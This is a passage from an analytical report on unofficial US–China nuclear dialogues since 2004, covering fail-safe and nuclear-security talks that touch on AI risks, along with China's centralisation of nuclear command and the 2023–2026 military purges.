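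Lastly, dialogues train people. Founders Pledge cites private workshops that the psychologist Herbert Kelman ran for Israelis and Palestinians in the 1970s and 1980s. Many participants later became official negotiators. Dialogues succeed as training if people who attend as young scholars later hold posts in which they use what they learned. Roberts attended most of the US–China nuclear meetings and ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013, but he was already studying China's nuclear weapons before the series began. The dialogues may have improved his judgement without being the reason he was appointed.

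### How military contacts resumed in 2023

Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, has given the clearest American account of officials testing an idea in Track II. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan, and Beijing responded by suspending all communication between the two militaries, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-China military talks on air and maritime safety resume* (2024) recounts. American officials wanted to restore contact, but if they formally proposed it, Beijing could publicly refuse or demand something in return.

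Instead, "We floated some ideas in Track Two dialogues," Beran told NPR in a report carried by KPBS, *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*. The ideas covered what resumed contacts could look like, how senior the officers should be and what they should discuss. The officials then negotiated over these ideas through formal channels.

Signs of a thaw came in autumn 2023. On 26 October, Fortune's *China and U.S. appear to restart military talks* (2023), an Associated Press report, cited Chinese accounts, not yet confirmed by Washington, that the two militaries were starting to talk again. In early November, about half a dozen retired American officers went to Beijing to meet retired Chinese officers of similar rank. Among them were Curtis Scaparrotti, a former NATO supreme commander, and Michael Rogers, a former director of the National Security Agency. The Wire China (2024) reports that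 Pentagon and White House officials had asked them to gauge China's readiness.

This was probably the meeting described in the Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024), at which four retired American generals and five Chinese counterparts talked for three days in Beijing that month. It was the twelfth round of a series that had changed its American organiser.

About a week after the retired officers met, Biden and Xi agreed at their summit in Woodside, California, to restore military contacts. The first formal in-person meeting followed at the Pentagon on 8 and 9 January 2024 (Kuramitsu, 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). The two sides resumed talks on maritime and air safety in Hawaii in early April.

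Beran was one of the officials involved, so Beran's account is good evidence that officials used Track II, but weaker evidence that Track II was decisive. Beran did not name the dialogues or say which ideas survived the official negotiation. Beran will also soon lead the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several Track II dialogues. The retired officers' trip cannot have started the thaw if the militaries were already talking in October, and both governments had reason to want something to announce at the summit. Once both governments were willing to make a deal, the dialogues probably helped officials make an offer Beijing would accept.

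### Why nuclear risk suits the format

Nuclear secrecy makes even general explanations valuable. The United States publishes long reviews of its nuclear policy, but China publishes much less, so Americans can learn things from a dialogue that no public document contains. Similarly, Soviet moderates during the Cold War relied on foreign contacts for basic figures on the balance of forces because their own government kept those figures from them, according to the historian Matthew Evangelista, whom Founders Pledge cites.

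Unofficial participants can also say things that would be politically damaging for a president to say. For years, the Chinese asked the United States to accept that the two countries were mutually vulnerable. Santoro and Gromoll write that senior Americans in the nuclear series readily agreed this was already an "objective fact", but explained that no president could say so to Congress, the public and allies such as Japan. The Chinese learned that the obstacle was political, which would not have been clear from an official refusal.

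Many nuclear problems have a technical part that experts can discuss without classified information. The best-known example comes from the Pugwash conferences, which brought together American and Soviet scientists. The two governments were deadlocked over a ban on nuclear tests because the United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to tell secret tests from earthquakes. Pugwash participants proposed "black box" seismic detectors instead. The governments never used them, but the proposal revived the talks, which eventually led to the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

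American and Chinese experts have found similar common ground on technical questions of nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear materials and facilities from theft and sabotage. In July 2026, they met at a training centre near Beijing that the two countries had built together. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps run the dialogue, reports in *When Official Channels Close, Track IIs Keep Diplomacy Moving* that they discussed using AI to rehearse realistic attacks and to keep better track of nuclear material. They also considered how AI could help hackers or make staff too dependent on it. Both delegations agreed that humans must stay involved in every AI-assisted decision at a nuclear facility.

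Neither country loses a military advantage by protecting its reactors from thieves. Questions about AI and second-strike forces are harder, because the details one country would share to reassure its rival may also help that rival to attack.

### Why it also fits badly

Participants may not know the facts that matter most. A retired officer's knowledge goes out of date, and a professor may never have had access to secrets. If a Chinese expert says that no AI system can trigger a nuclear alert in China, the Americans have to work out whether the expert knows this, only believes it, or has instructions to say it. If the expert does know, the evidence is probably classified. Participants are therefore better able to explain how a false alarm could arise than to establish whether a particular warning system is prone to one.

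Participants in a Track II dialogue cannot commit their governments. Even when Americans privately acknowledged mutual vulnerability, Chinese planners could not assume that Washington would limit its missile defences. By the mid-2010s several Chinese participants supported official nuclear talks but could not bring them about, and one told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

CSIS reports that participants from both countries see less demand for ideas from their governments than before. It also reports that Chinese experts face professional risk if a proposal seems to depart from the party line when officials have not asked for new thinking. Xi's centralisation of nuclear policy increases this risk.

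### What critics say

In *The United States and China—Designing a Shared Future* (2023), Amanda Kerrigan, Lydia Grek and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed US–China Track II dialogues and their record, and asked what makes them succeed. They concluded that mistrust was stifling the dialogues' impact, but still recommended a new one on how the two countries could coexist in the long term.

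This is less contradictory than it looks, because a dialogue can correct misreadings even though it cannot remove a real conflict of interest, such as the one over Taiwan. The study describes a "spiral of hostility" in which officials on each side think they have sent a clear message and assume bad intentions when the other side misreads it. RAND's later project, which led to *Stabilizing US China Rivalry*, was more cautious. It did not assume that a full agenda for coexistence was plausible yet, and looked for ways to stabilise the rivalry instead.

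Critics complain that unofficial talks take the place of official action, and they have some evidence. After repeated American requests for official nuclear talks, the Chinese began to answer that such talks were unnecessary because the Track 1.5 dialogue was already working well. The Quincy Institute's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication* (2023) points out that despite years of unofficial dialogues and crisis simulations, official arrangements are limited mostly to communication links and non-binding guidelines.

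But ending the Track 1.5 dialogue did not quickly bring China to official talks, which suggests that the dialogue was not what had kept it away. American officials suspended the dialogue in 2019, partly out of frustration at China's refusal to hold official talks, and four years passed before the only official round, in November 2023. China had other reasons to refuse, including its fear that the Americans would press for more openness about its forces.

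Practitioners disagree about how much a dialogue has to achieve. Santoro thinks reviving the nuclear dialogues would be almost pointless unless both sides treated official talks as the urgent goal. Thornton and Lee (2023), in *Avoiding Fatalism in U.S.-China Relations*, argue that exploration and learning are important in themselves and that not every dialogue has to produce an agreement. Wheeler (2014), in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, took a middle position: the talks were worth continuing as long as nobody expected too much of them. Thornton and Lee are right that a meeting can be useful without an agreement, but it is very hard to call a dialogue a failure if it never has to produce anything, whereas a funder can check whether a dialogue meets Santoro's standard.

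Statistical evidence on whether unofficial dialogue works is inconclusive. Founders Pledge cites a study of conflict mediation by Tobias Böhmelt, who found that official mediation was about 1.2 times as effective when unofficial efforts supported it. The charity funds such efforts, but it calls this evidence weak because unofficial mediators may prefer disputes that are easier to solve.

A second criticism, rightly made, is that participants shape their messages for the other side. The Chinese arrived with talking points, and American officials advised the American participants on what to convey. A delegation might exaggerate its country's military AI to intimidate a rival, or play down a weapon to reassure one. Founders Pledge recommends asking for evidence and comparing claims across several dialogues and with sources such as satellite images. That helps with missile silos, which satellites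 can see, but much less with software. A scripted message can still be informative, because it shows what a government wants its rival to believe. Some critics add that Americans give away more than they learn. Santoro and Gromoll answer that most of what the Americans explained was already public, while the Chinese gave them rare information.

The third criticism is that organisers select agreeable people. Someone who thinks the other country never keeps its word is unlikely to spend years at these meetings. CSIS advises choosing participants partly for their rapport with the other side, which improves the conversation but may exclude people whom an agreement would have to satisfy. Founders Pledge sees a slight liberal bias in some dialogues and suggests inviting more conservatives so that the work can survive a change of government. This matters now because the Trump administration is less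 engaged with the dialogues than its predecessors were, according to some participants interviewed by NPR. American experts can agree on a sensible proposal with their Chinese counterparts and then find no one in their own government willing to consider it.

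## The nuclear dialogues since 2004 and what they achieved

The longest test of these methods was the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, the Track 1.5 series that the Pentagon funded from 2004 to 2019. Several smaller dialogues have followed. There is good evidence of what the participants learned from each other, but very little evidence that either government changed a policy as a result.

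### How the Pentagon came to fund a dialogue

Scientists from the two countries had discussed arms control since 1988, through a committee of the US National Academies and its Chinese counterpart. The countries' nuclear weapons laboratories also held exchanges in the 1990s, until Washington stopped them in 1998 amid allegations of Chinese spying. Roberts writes that Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to a high-level official nuclear dialogue, but China was then reluctant to hold it. In 2002 Bates Gill, an American China scholar, convened an informal round table in Beijing. It went well enough that the participants began lobbying Washington for a regular series.

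The George W. Bush administration was receptive to the dialogues. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted the American and Chinese militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works on weapons of mass destruction, agreed to fund the series, which eventually cost roughly $5 million.

The meetings alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. The Beijing rounds were larger and more formal, growing from 29 participants in 2004 to more than 80. They gave the Americans access to senior Chinese officers and diplomats. The Hawaii rounds had a higher proportion of academics and spent more time on concepts and scenarios. The talks were scripted for the first few years and then became more open, but by the mid-2010s the two sides were repeating themselves on many subjects.

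### What the Americans learned about Chinese doctrine

In 2008 the American participants learned that China had held a high-level review of whether to keep, qualify or abandon its promise of no first use. Improvements in American weapons had raised doubts about whether China's small force could survive an attack and retaliate. According to Roberts, the Chinese said their leaders had kept the promise and had decided to address any weakness first by improving the force's quality, because a large increase in numbers would contradict China's "peaceful rise". The Chinese participants disagreed among themselves about how large a force China needed. Some thought it had to be able to land thousands of warheads on the United States, while others thought it was enough if Washington could not be sure of stopping every warhead.

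Santoro and Gromoll report that a few Chinese participants thought China could not keep its no-first-use promise if American conventional missiles were destroying its nuclear forces. Others asked whether the promise covered Taiwan, since Beijing regards the island as part of China. No official Chinese statement has discussed the promise this openly.

The Americans also learned why their reassurances about missile defence did not work. US officials had said for years that their defences were too limited to stop a large Russian or Chinese attack. But China planned only to retaliate with whatever survived a first strike. If, for example, China had 100 missiles able to reach the United States and a first strike destroyed 90, a defence that could stop ten missiles would be almost useless against the full force but could stop every survivor. Roberts counts this among the main lessons of the series,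 and adds that Washington did not change its reassurances in response.

The most alarming misunderstanding concerned satellites. Some Chinese participants reasoned that because the American military depends so heavily on satellites, destroying them quickly would force the United States to back down. The Americans answered that such an attack would be highly escalatory and could justify a nuclear response in some circumstances. The Chinese "seemed incredulous", Santoro and Gromoll write, and both sides then took the subject much more seriously. It is not known whether the PLA changed its plans.

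Discussion of Taiwan revealed a similar problem. Each side thought it had more at stake than the other, so it expected its threats to be believed and the other side to have to decide whether to escalate. They could not both be right, and a war could start while both still held this view.

Explaining a concern could also have the opposite of its intended effect. The Americans raised concerns about China's practice of basing nuclear and conventional missiles together, which makes it harder to attack one kind without hitting the other. The Chinese replied that these concerns made them more confident in the practice.

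The dialogues gave the Americans a reason why China might build up its nuclear arsenal, but no indication of how large the build-up would be or when it would start. Chinese participants had said repeatedly that China preferred quality to quantity and did not seek parity with the United States. The first of these statements was a poor guide to the years that followed, in which the arsenal roughly tripled. But at a Track II meeting in Beijing in autumn 2019, Chinese participants also warned that American missile defences, conventional strike weapons and surveillance could lead China to enlarge its force.

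AI received little attention in these years. Yao Yunzhu, the retired PLA major general, lists it among the technologies discussed in the series, but Li Bin, an arms control specialist at Tsinghua University, recalls in the same volume that new technologies other than missile defence received "little or no attention".

### Why official talks did not follow

Washington hoped from early on that the series would lead to official talks. Presidents Bush and Hu Jintao agreed to such talks in 2006, and in April 2008 the two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon. They planned a second session, but it was cancelled later that year in a general suspension of military exchanges after an American arms sale to Taiwan. The official talks of 2023 ended in much the same way.

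The Obama administration tried to use information as leverage by offering China a detailed briefing on its 2010 review of nuclear policy, but only through an official channel. China declined. Santoro and Gromoll assume that Beijing expected to get the information elsewhere, a reasonable expectation since the Pentagon had published an unclassified version of the review.

After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, the organisers were ready to draft an agenda for official talks. Roberts believes the Chinese experts were by then apparently unanimous in advising their leaders to accept the American invitation, and that the Communist Party rejected their advice. If so, better meetings between the experts could not have brought about official talks.

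The series then declined quickly. In 2018 the Chinese side postponed the Beijing round, which Yao attributes to US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head. No Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii the following year. Accounts give different dates for the end of the series because it ended in stages. The Pentagon agency decided in 2019 to stop its support, but the Chinese partner had until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing round. When it did not, the Americans formally ended both halves of the series. The agency was frustrated with China and also wanted to spend the money on dialogues with American allies and partners.

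### How participants judged the series

Santoro and Gromoll call the series a "mixed success". Roberts, writing for the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, calls it a success that "exceeded expectations". The two accounts describe much the same events, and both list the lack of official talks as a failure.

Santoro and Gromoll disagree with Roberts mainly about what the series was for. They write that the main American objective was to prepare for official talks, and by that standard the series failed at its most important task. Roberts says that there were no clear objectives at the start and that the organisers wanted to find out what was possible, so by that standard almost anything learned counts as a gain. Both descriptions fit part of the history. Rumsfeld's aim of demystification did not require official talks, but American officials came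 to care much more about the talks, and ended the series partly because it had not produced them.

Santoro and Gromoll think the two sides came closer to a common definition of strategic stability. Roberts lists among the disappointments that the two sides never agreed on what endangers stability or how to protect it. Both assessments can be true, since two governments may define stability the same way and still blame each other for undermining it.

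Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who contributed to Roberts's volume, was more critical of how the meetings worked. Dunn thought the participants kept returning to the same complaints when they should have built on points already agreed. For example, they held parallel briefings on missile defence but never followed them with a joint analysis.

None of these judgements is independent, because those who made them took part in the dialogue, and the agency that had funded the series also sponsored Santoro and Gromoll's review. Their criticisms are therefore more persuasive than their praise. Two years later Santoro was more doubtful and wrote that nobody could establish whether the dialogues had brought official talks any closer or had only been "talk shops".

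### Cyberattacks on nuclear command

Narrower work continued after the main series ended. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published a joint report, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*, on the danger of a cyberattack affecting nuclear command. Tianjiao Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai who has taken part in several Track II dialogues, discusses what became of the report in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025).

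Chinese experts worry that the victim may not know who the attacker was. According to Jiang, the dialogue urged both governments to pay attention to the links between cyber operations and nuclear systems, but its points "were not reflected in US-China policy outcomes".

Jiang can only judge what is public, and either government could have secretly told its hackers to stay away from certain networks. But no public agreement between the two countries protects nuclear command from cyberattack, and one would be difficult to reach. The United States has long worked on ways to disable enemy missiles before launch, including cyber operations to cut their links to command. If it promised not to hack Chinese nuclear command, it would give up part of that option against China. Many nuclear command networks also serve conventional forces, which both militaries would expect to attack in a war.

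The two governments also have very little trust in each other. Washington accuses China of a series of hacking campaigns with names ending in "Typhoon". In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security said it had evidence that the US National Security Agency had been attacking China's national time service since 2022.

Jiang wants to revive the idea and extend it to AI. The two countries would explore a commitment not to attack AI systems inside each other's nuclear command, including by data poisoning (corrupting the information an AI system learns from or analyses). They would first need a way to tell which systems to avoid.

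### The Shanghai meeting of March 2024

The first detailed American–Chinese discussion of nuclear weapons in five years took place at a Shanghai hotel in March 2024. About half a dozen American scholars and former officials met for two days with Chinese scholars and analysts, several of them former PLA officers. Santoro organised the American side. Reuters made the meeting public three months later in a report that Dawn published as *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024).

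The Americans asked whether China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese answered that they would not make nuclear threats. Santoro recalled them saying they were "absolutely convinced that they are able to prevail in a conventional fight".

This was less reassuring than it sounds, because it did not address the possibility of defeat. The Americans had asked what China would do if it were losing, and the Chinese replied that it would win. The Pentagon had concluded the previous October that China would consider nuclear use if a conventional defeat in Taiwan threatened Communist Party rule. It was still useful to learn that former officers were so confident, though their confidence could make a war more likely.

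The Chinese also said that their country stood by no first use and minimum deterrence and did not want parity with the United States. Santoro summarised their message as being that nothing had changed and the Americans were exaggerating. Lyle Morris of the Asia Society Policy Institute, another American delegate, confirmed Santoro's account. The Chinese gave no details of the build-up that had prompted the Americans' questions, describing it in general terms as a response to better American missile defences, better surveillance and stronger alliances. One delegate cited studies finding that China's weapons were still vulnerable to an American strike.

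The State Department knew about the meeting but did not take part. A spokesperson said such talks could be "beneficial" but could not replace formal negotiations, because Chinese nuclear issues are "often highly compartmentalised" and official negotiators can speak with authority. This is a serious objection, particularly to the reassurance about Taiwan. Retired officers and scholars may sincerely believe that China would never use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan, but they may not know what its leaders would decide if a war were going badly.

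Santoro's team prepared a report for the US government but did not plan to publish it. No Chinese delegate commented to Reuters. But in September 2024, Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank in Beijing, described the meeting in the Chinese magazine *World Affairs*. Sinification published an English translation, *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*.

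Liu Chong had the impression that the two sides were losing progress they had made. American scholars in the earlier dialogues had accepted that the United States was vulnerable to China, but in Shanghai a well-known American scholar said the United States could accept Chinese retaliation only with a few warheads. Retaliation with dozens or hundreds would be an "existential threat". This was one person's view, but the earlier acceptance had also come from individuals. Liu Chong's account shows how easily a point of agreement in Track II can disappear when the circumstances or the people change.

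Liu Chong then argued that Americans should welcome a larger Chinese arsenal. In Liu's view, if China could retaliate on a large scale, the United States would have less reason to strike first, and China would be no more likely to do so. The risk of nuclear war would therefore fall. Liu concluded that any American who still objected must want to keep the option of threatening China with nuclear weapons.

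The argument is reasonable about a surprise attack, but its conclusion does not follow, because Americans have other reasons to object. In 2020 Roberts asked whether a stronger nuclear force would make China more assertive with its conventional forces, believing that the United States would not dare to escalate. An American could worry about this without wanting to attack China. This answer would probably not satisfy Liu Chong, since Chinese participants in these dialogues have tended to see the threat of nuclear escalation in a conventional war as coercion in itself.

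The participants also disagreed significantly about how AI, cyber operations, space systems and hypersonic weapons affect strategic stability. Liu Chong does not say who took which position. The participants generally agreed that these technologies could make a crisis escalate faster and become harder to manage.

The two published accounts of the meeting overlap little. The Americans emphasised what the Chinese had said about Taiwan and no first use, which Liu Chong did not describe, while he emphasised the American's new distinction, which they did not mention to Reuters. Each side publicised what it had found most important in the other's remarks, so a reader with only one account would misjudge the meeting.

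### The fail-safe dialogues

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, chose fail-safe reviews as a subject, on which neither government would have to give anything up. In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear weapons, warning systems and command procedures for ways the weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The dangers covered include false warning of an attack. The United States carried out one review from 1990 to 1992 and another from 2022 to 2024. NTI wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out one.

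The first dialogue took place in Beijing from 11 to 13 October 2024. Former American and Asian officials and experts met current and former Chinese officials and experts, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). The Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank, hosted it with support from NTI and the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (APLN), a Seoul-based group of former leaders and specialists.

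The same organisations met again in October 2025. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, and Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, led the American delegation, which NTI says also met Chinese government officials. APLN's *Pathways to Facilitate Global Fail-Safe* describes the first dialogue as mostly about concepts and the second as more practical. At the second, the delegates compared how the two countries' institutions and regulations deal with such risks.

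NTI's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* lists the points the participants agreed on. A fail-safe review needs a leader's commitment but no treaty, negotiation or verification, and a government does not have to share the results. The American reviews could serve as models, although carrying out the recommendations of the first took several years and two presidencies. Experts could also work out joint measures, such as ways to give leaders more time to decide, and pass them to officials conducting a review.

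The summary names AI, along with cyber operations and space systems, among the technologies that could create weaknesses in nuclear systems and lead to mistaken, accidental or unauthorised use. The participants listed this as a subject for future work but did not propose a specific safeguard. A fail-safe review would be well suited to finding one, because reviewers with access to secret systems could check things that Track II participants cannot, such as whether two supposedly independent warning channels rely on the same AI model.

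The secrecy that makes such a review acceptable also limits what it can achieve. A thorough Chinese review could prevent an accidental launch even if no American heard of it. But if China announced a review and published nothing, the Americans could not tell whether it had been thorough, so it would do little to reduce their fear of a Chinese mistake. The review would also not reduce China's fear of an American first strike, because such a strike would be deliberate and authorised.

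The organisers left Beijing planning to promote a fail-safe review in China, while NTI would press Washington to carry out the findings of the latest American review. They would also try to obtain a statement on fail-safe from the five recognised nuclear powers and raise the dialogue to Track 1.5. Whichever of the two countries had the better relationship with a nuclear-armed state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would approach it. The Chinese side invited American non-officials to an arms control forum that China's defence ministry would host in Changsha in 2026.

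They also planned a third dialogue in Beijing for about October 2026, which appears to have taken place. On 12 November 2026 NTI announced that former senior US officials and its own experts had met Chinese counterparts in Beijing and advanced the fail-safe dialogue.

There is no public sign that China has started a review. In spring 2026, NTI still described its work with Grandview and APLN as building awareness of the idea and support for it in China. The idea has at least spread among Chinese experts. Jiang recommends that both countries strengthen their reviews of nuclear safety and security, and share the lessons they can discuss openly.

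NTI has also started a two-year project with the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, Carnegie's partner on the cyber report, to develop joint recommendations on managing the two countries' strategic competition. Grandview runs another series with Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation. The China-United States Exchange Foundation, which supported the third meeting in December 2025, reports that it covered nuclear deterrence and the effects of AI on nuclear security (CUSEF, 2025).

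### The nuclear-security dialogue

The dialogue on protecting nuclear materials and facilities has had the easiest subject and has met several times since 2018. NTI runs it with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the State Nuclear Security Technology Center, which operates the training centre near Beijing. More than 20 experts attended the October 2025 meeting, including some from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons.

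Besides the AI uses and risks described earlier, participants in the July 2026 round discussed how to regulate small modular reactors and how to strengthen the norm against attacking civilian nuclear facilities. They also looked ahead to a 2027 review of the international convention on protecting nuclear material. NTI reports that they identified opportunities for the two governments to cooperate, as well as next steps.

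Nuclear security used to be mainly a matter for officials. Roberts recalls that the Track 1.5 series dropped it as a regular subject because the two governments were already working on it so actively. Official cooperation has since broken down. The unofficial dialogue now keeps the specialists in touch, but it has done much less to restore cooperation between the governments.

### Which results are documented

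Knowledge is the best-documented result of the dialogues, because American and Chinese participants describe some of the same lessons. Yao writes that after several rounds the Americans stopped questioning whether China's no-first-use promise was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. Most of the Chinese came to understand that the American refusal to make the same promise did not mean that the United States planned to strike first. It is much less clear how much of this reached either country's leaders.

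The English–Chinese glossary of 2008 is public. Participants on both sides say communication improved as they learned each other's terms, but 20 years after the first meeting, the Shanghai participants were still arguing over what "mutual vulnerability" meant.

The dialogues also left well-documented habits of contact. In September 2020, months after the Pentagon series formally ended, about a dozen experts from each country met online to review it. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a partner in that series, now helps run the nuclear-security dialogue. But these contacts did not make up for the loss of regular meetings. Reuters found that, of the semi-official discussions that resumed after the pandemic, only the Shanghai meeting had dealt with nuclear weapons in detail.

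The evidence is weakest for changes in policy. Roberts says the Pentagon series informed American policy, partly by floating "a few trial balloons", but does not name a decision that it changed. Roberts also writes in the same assessment that US policy had not adapted to what the meetings revealed. On the Chinese side, participants reported in 2016 that the PLA had been told to work out how far the United States and Russia would have to cut their arsenals before China could join arms control talks. Nothing shows that the dialogue prompted this study, and China has not joined such talks.

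In 2026, Chinese officials suggested laboratory visits. Washington would also be open to discussing visits to nuclear testing sites, according to Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Chinese participants in the Pentagon series had similarly suggested that China send observers to US–Russian arms control talks and practice inspections. Those earlier meetings may have made Chinese officials more comfortable with the idea of visits, but no public evidence connects them to the 2026 suggestion.

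## How nuclear planning in China was centralised

A few people at the top of the Communist Party have always held the authority to use China's nuclear weapons. Weapons scientists, diplomats and scholars helped earlier leaders decide how many weapons China needed and what they were for, but Xi Jinping's centralisation has made that group smaller.

Two party bodies decide on nuclear use. The Central Military Commission (CMC) commands the armed forces, and the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee lead the party. Leveringhaus writes in *The Domestic Politics Behind China's Strategic Force Improvements* that Xi has publicly reaffirmed their control over any use or threatened use of strategic weapons. Xi heads both bodies and is the only civilian on the CMC.

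### Who advised earlier leaders

Leading weapons scientists had direct access to China's leaders in the early years of the nuclear programme and, according to Zhao, significantly influenced their thinking. After China opened up under Deng Xiaoping, many of the scientists met Western counterparts to discuss arms control. Partly because of these meetings, many senior scientists argued for restraint inside the Chinese system. Leveringhaus writes that engineers, physicists, think-tank analysts and academics contributed to national debates on nuclear strategy under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao. They also helped get China to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996.

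The leaders could still ignore them. Before the first nuclear test in 1964, Mao Zedong could test as soon as the device was ready or wait until China was closer to a usable weapon. Waiting made more technical sense, because a test would expose the programme to attack or sabotage before China could deter an attacker. Mao chose to test early, on the grounds that nuclear weapons were mainly meant to "scare people".

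Some of the restraint also came from Mao and Deng, who both gave clear instructions to keep the force modest. Deng also put economic development ahead of the military. Mao had enormous personal power and still kept the arsenal small, so centralisation alone cannot explain why China is now building a large one, though it can explain why the build-up has been fast and met little argument once a leader wanted it.

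### Xi's direct interest in the missile force

Jiang had asked for a "lean and effective" nuclear force. In December 2012, weeks after taking power, Xi told officers of the Second Artillery, which then operated China's land-based missiles, to build a "powerful" one. Zhao notes that previous leaders had rarely used that word for it, and that its commanders treated the instruction as very important in later articles.

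In 2014, Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college, published an account of what Xi had told the officers. Xi reportedly listed the political role of nuclear weapons first, the diplomatic second and the military third. He also reportedly praised Russia for giving its nuclear forces priority while its economy declined. Zhao concludes that China was already considering important changes to its nuclear policy by 2014.

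In December 2015 Xi raised the Second Artillery from a branch of the military to a full service and renamed it the Rocket Force. He visited its headquarters the following year and told it to speed up its development. The force's declared mission had traditionally been retaliation, but official accounts have since added "strategic counterbalance", which roughly means using China's overall strength to make the United States more cautious, and "winning wars". Leveringhaus says it is unclear whether winning wars would involve nuclear weapons or only conventional missiles and other non-nuclear means.

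The same round of reforms changed who sat on the CMC. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias trace its membership in *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military*, a CSIS collection of essays by PLA specialists. The commission had grown to 11 members in 2004, when the commanders of the missile force and the other services gained seats. Czin and Matthias write that Xi cut it to seven in 2016: himself, two vice-chairmen and four officials responsible for the joint staff, political work, discipline and the defence ministry. The missile force's commander no longer had a seat by right, even though the force had become more prestigious.

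Chinese experts held a modest debate around 2016 about whether the country should expand its arsenal. According to Zhao, Xi's interest in a stronger force made the debate irrelevant. Some senior civilian experts also questioned heavy spending on missile silos because they worried about the effect on stability, especially if each missile carried several warheads. The military's view prevailed and the doubters went quiet. Zhao compares this with China's zero-COVID policy, which public health experts could not challenge because Xi had personally endorsed it.

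### Stricter secrecy

Beijing also tightened its confidentiality rules, which cut many nuclear experts off from internal information and discussions unless they had close links to official bodies. Zhao reports that the political climate now discourages experts from exchanging even public information in private. As a result, many know less about some aspects of China's forces than foreign researchers do. After foreigners published satellite images of the silo fields in 2021, state media said the silos were windmills, and many of China's general security experts dismissed the reports as Western disinformation.

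The missile force had its own tight rules before most of these changes. In 2012 Zhang Shengmin, then a political officer in the force, introduced 16 rules on what its party officials could say, according to UA.News' *Zhang Shengmin joins Chinese Communist Party Politburo*, which summarises a Japan Times report. He is now the only general left on the CMC.

Expert influence has also declined for more ordinary reasons. Leveringhaus mentions that experts lost opportunities to travel during and after the pandemic, and that several senior specialists are reaching retirement age. Universities have also come under closer party control, so the scholars who replace these specialists may face more scrutiny over what they say and write.

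### The purges of 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Xi began removing the leaders of the Rocket Force, which he had promoted. Its commander, Li Yuchao, lost his position, as did two of his deputies, Liu Guangbin and Zhang Zhenzhong, and a former commander, Zhou Yaning. Analysts linked the removals to corruption in buying equipment, and to reports of missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open. Zhao thinks such faults could also reflect the pressure on the force and its suppliers to expand quickly.

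The campaign then spread to other parts of the military. Wuthnow's *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* uses a US Defense Department list of 43 officers purged between 2023 and December 2025. Of the 15 removed before June 2024, 13 had worked in the Rocket Force or the department that develops military equipment. That month Xi told senior officers at Yan'an, the party's old revolutionary base, that investigators should widen their search. Of the next 25 officers removed, 21 came from elsewhere in the military. In October 2025 the party dismissed nine more senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the CMC.

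On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the joint staff. Zhang Youxia had been one of Xi's closest military allies, and their fathers had served together in the civil war. Both generals had combat experience, which is rare in a military that last fought a full-scale war in 1979. Their removal left the CMC with two members, Xi and Zhang Shengmin.

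The CMC has shrunk before. John Culver of the Brookings Institution writes in the CSIS collection that it went from ten members to four after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. But he thinks the present purge goes further, and the remaining general has spent his career mainly on discipline and personnel. Joel Wuthnow writes in his CSIS essay that the commission no longer functions as an effective decision-making body. The purge leaves Xi with no experienced operational commander on the commission that would help him decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, though it does not change who may order a launch.

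The purge has also reached the organisations that design and build nuclear weapons. In February 2026 China's legislature removed Liu Cangli, the long-serving head of the country's nuclear weapons academy (the China Academy of Engineering Physics), and Luo Qi, chief engineer of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC). RMF24's *Trzęsienie ziemi w chińskiej armii. "Lecą" kolejne głowy*, citing the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing gave no reason but that removal from the legislature usually comes before criminal charges.

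The following month, the profile of another weapons scientist, Zhao Xiangeng, disappeared from the Chinese Academy of Engineering's website, according to the Taiwanese outlet 自由財經. Zhao ran the weapons academy from 2008 to 2015, according to the Thai site MGR Online. Nobody has explained the deletion. These men came from the same institutions as the scientists who once advised the leadership, but how much influence they still had is unknown.

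### Changes later in 2026

The party has made some appointments since January, but none to the CMC. By August new generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior posts appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

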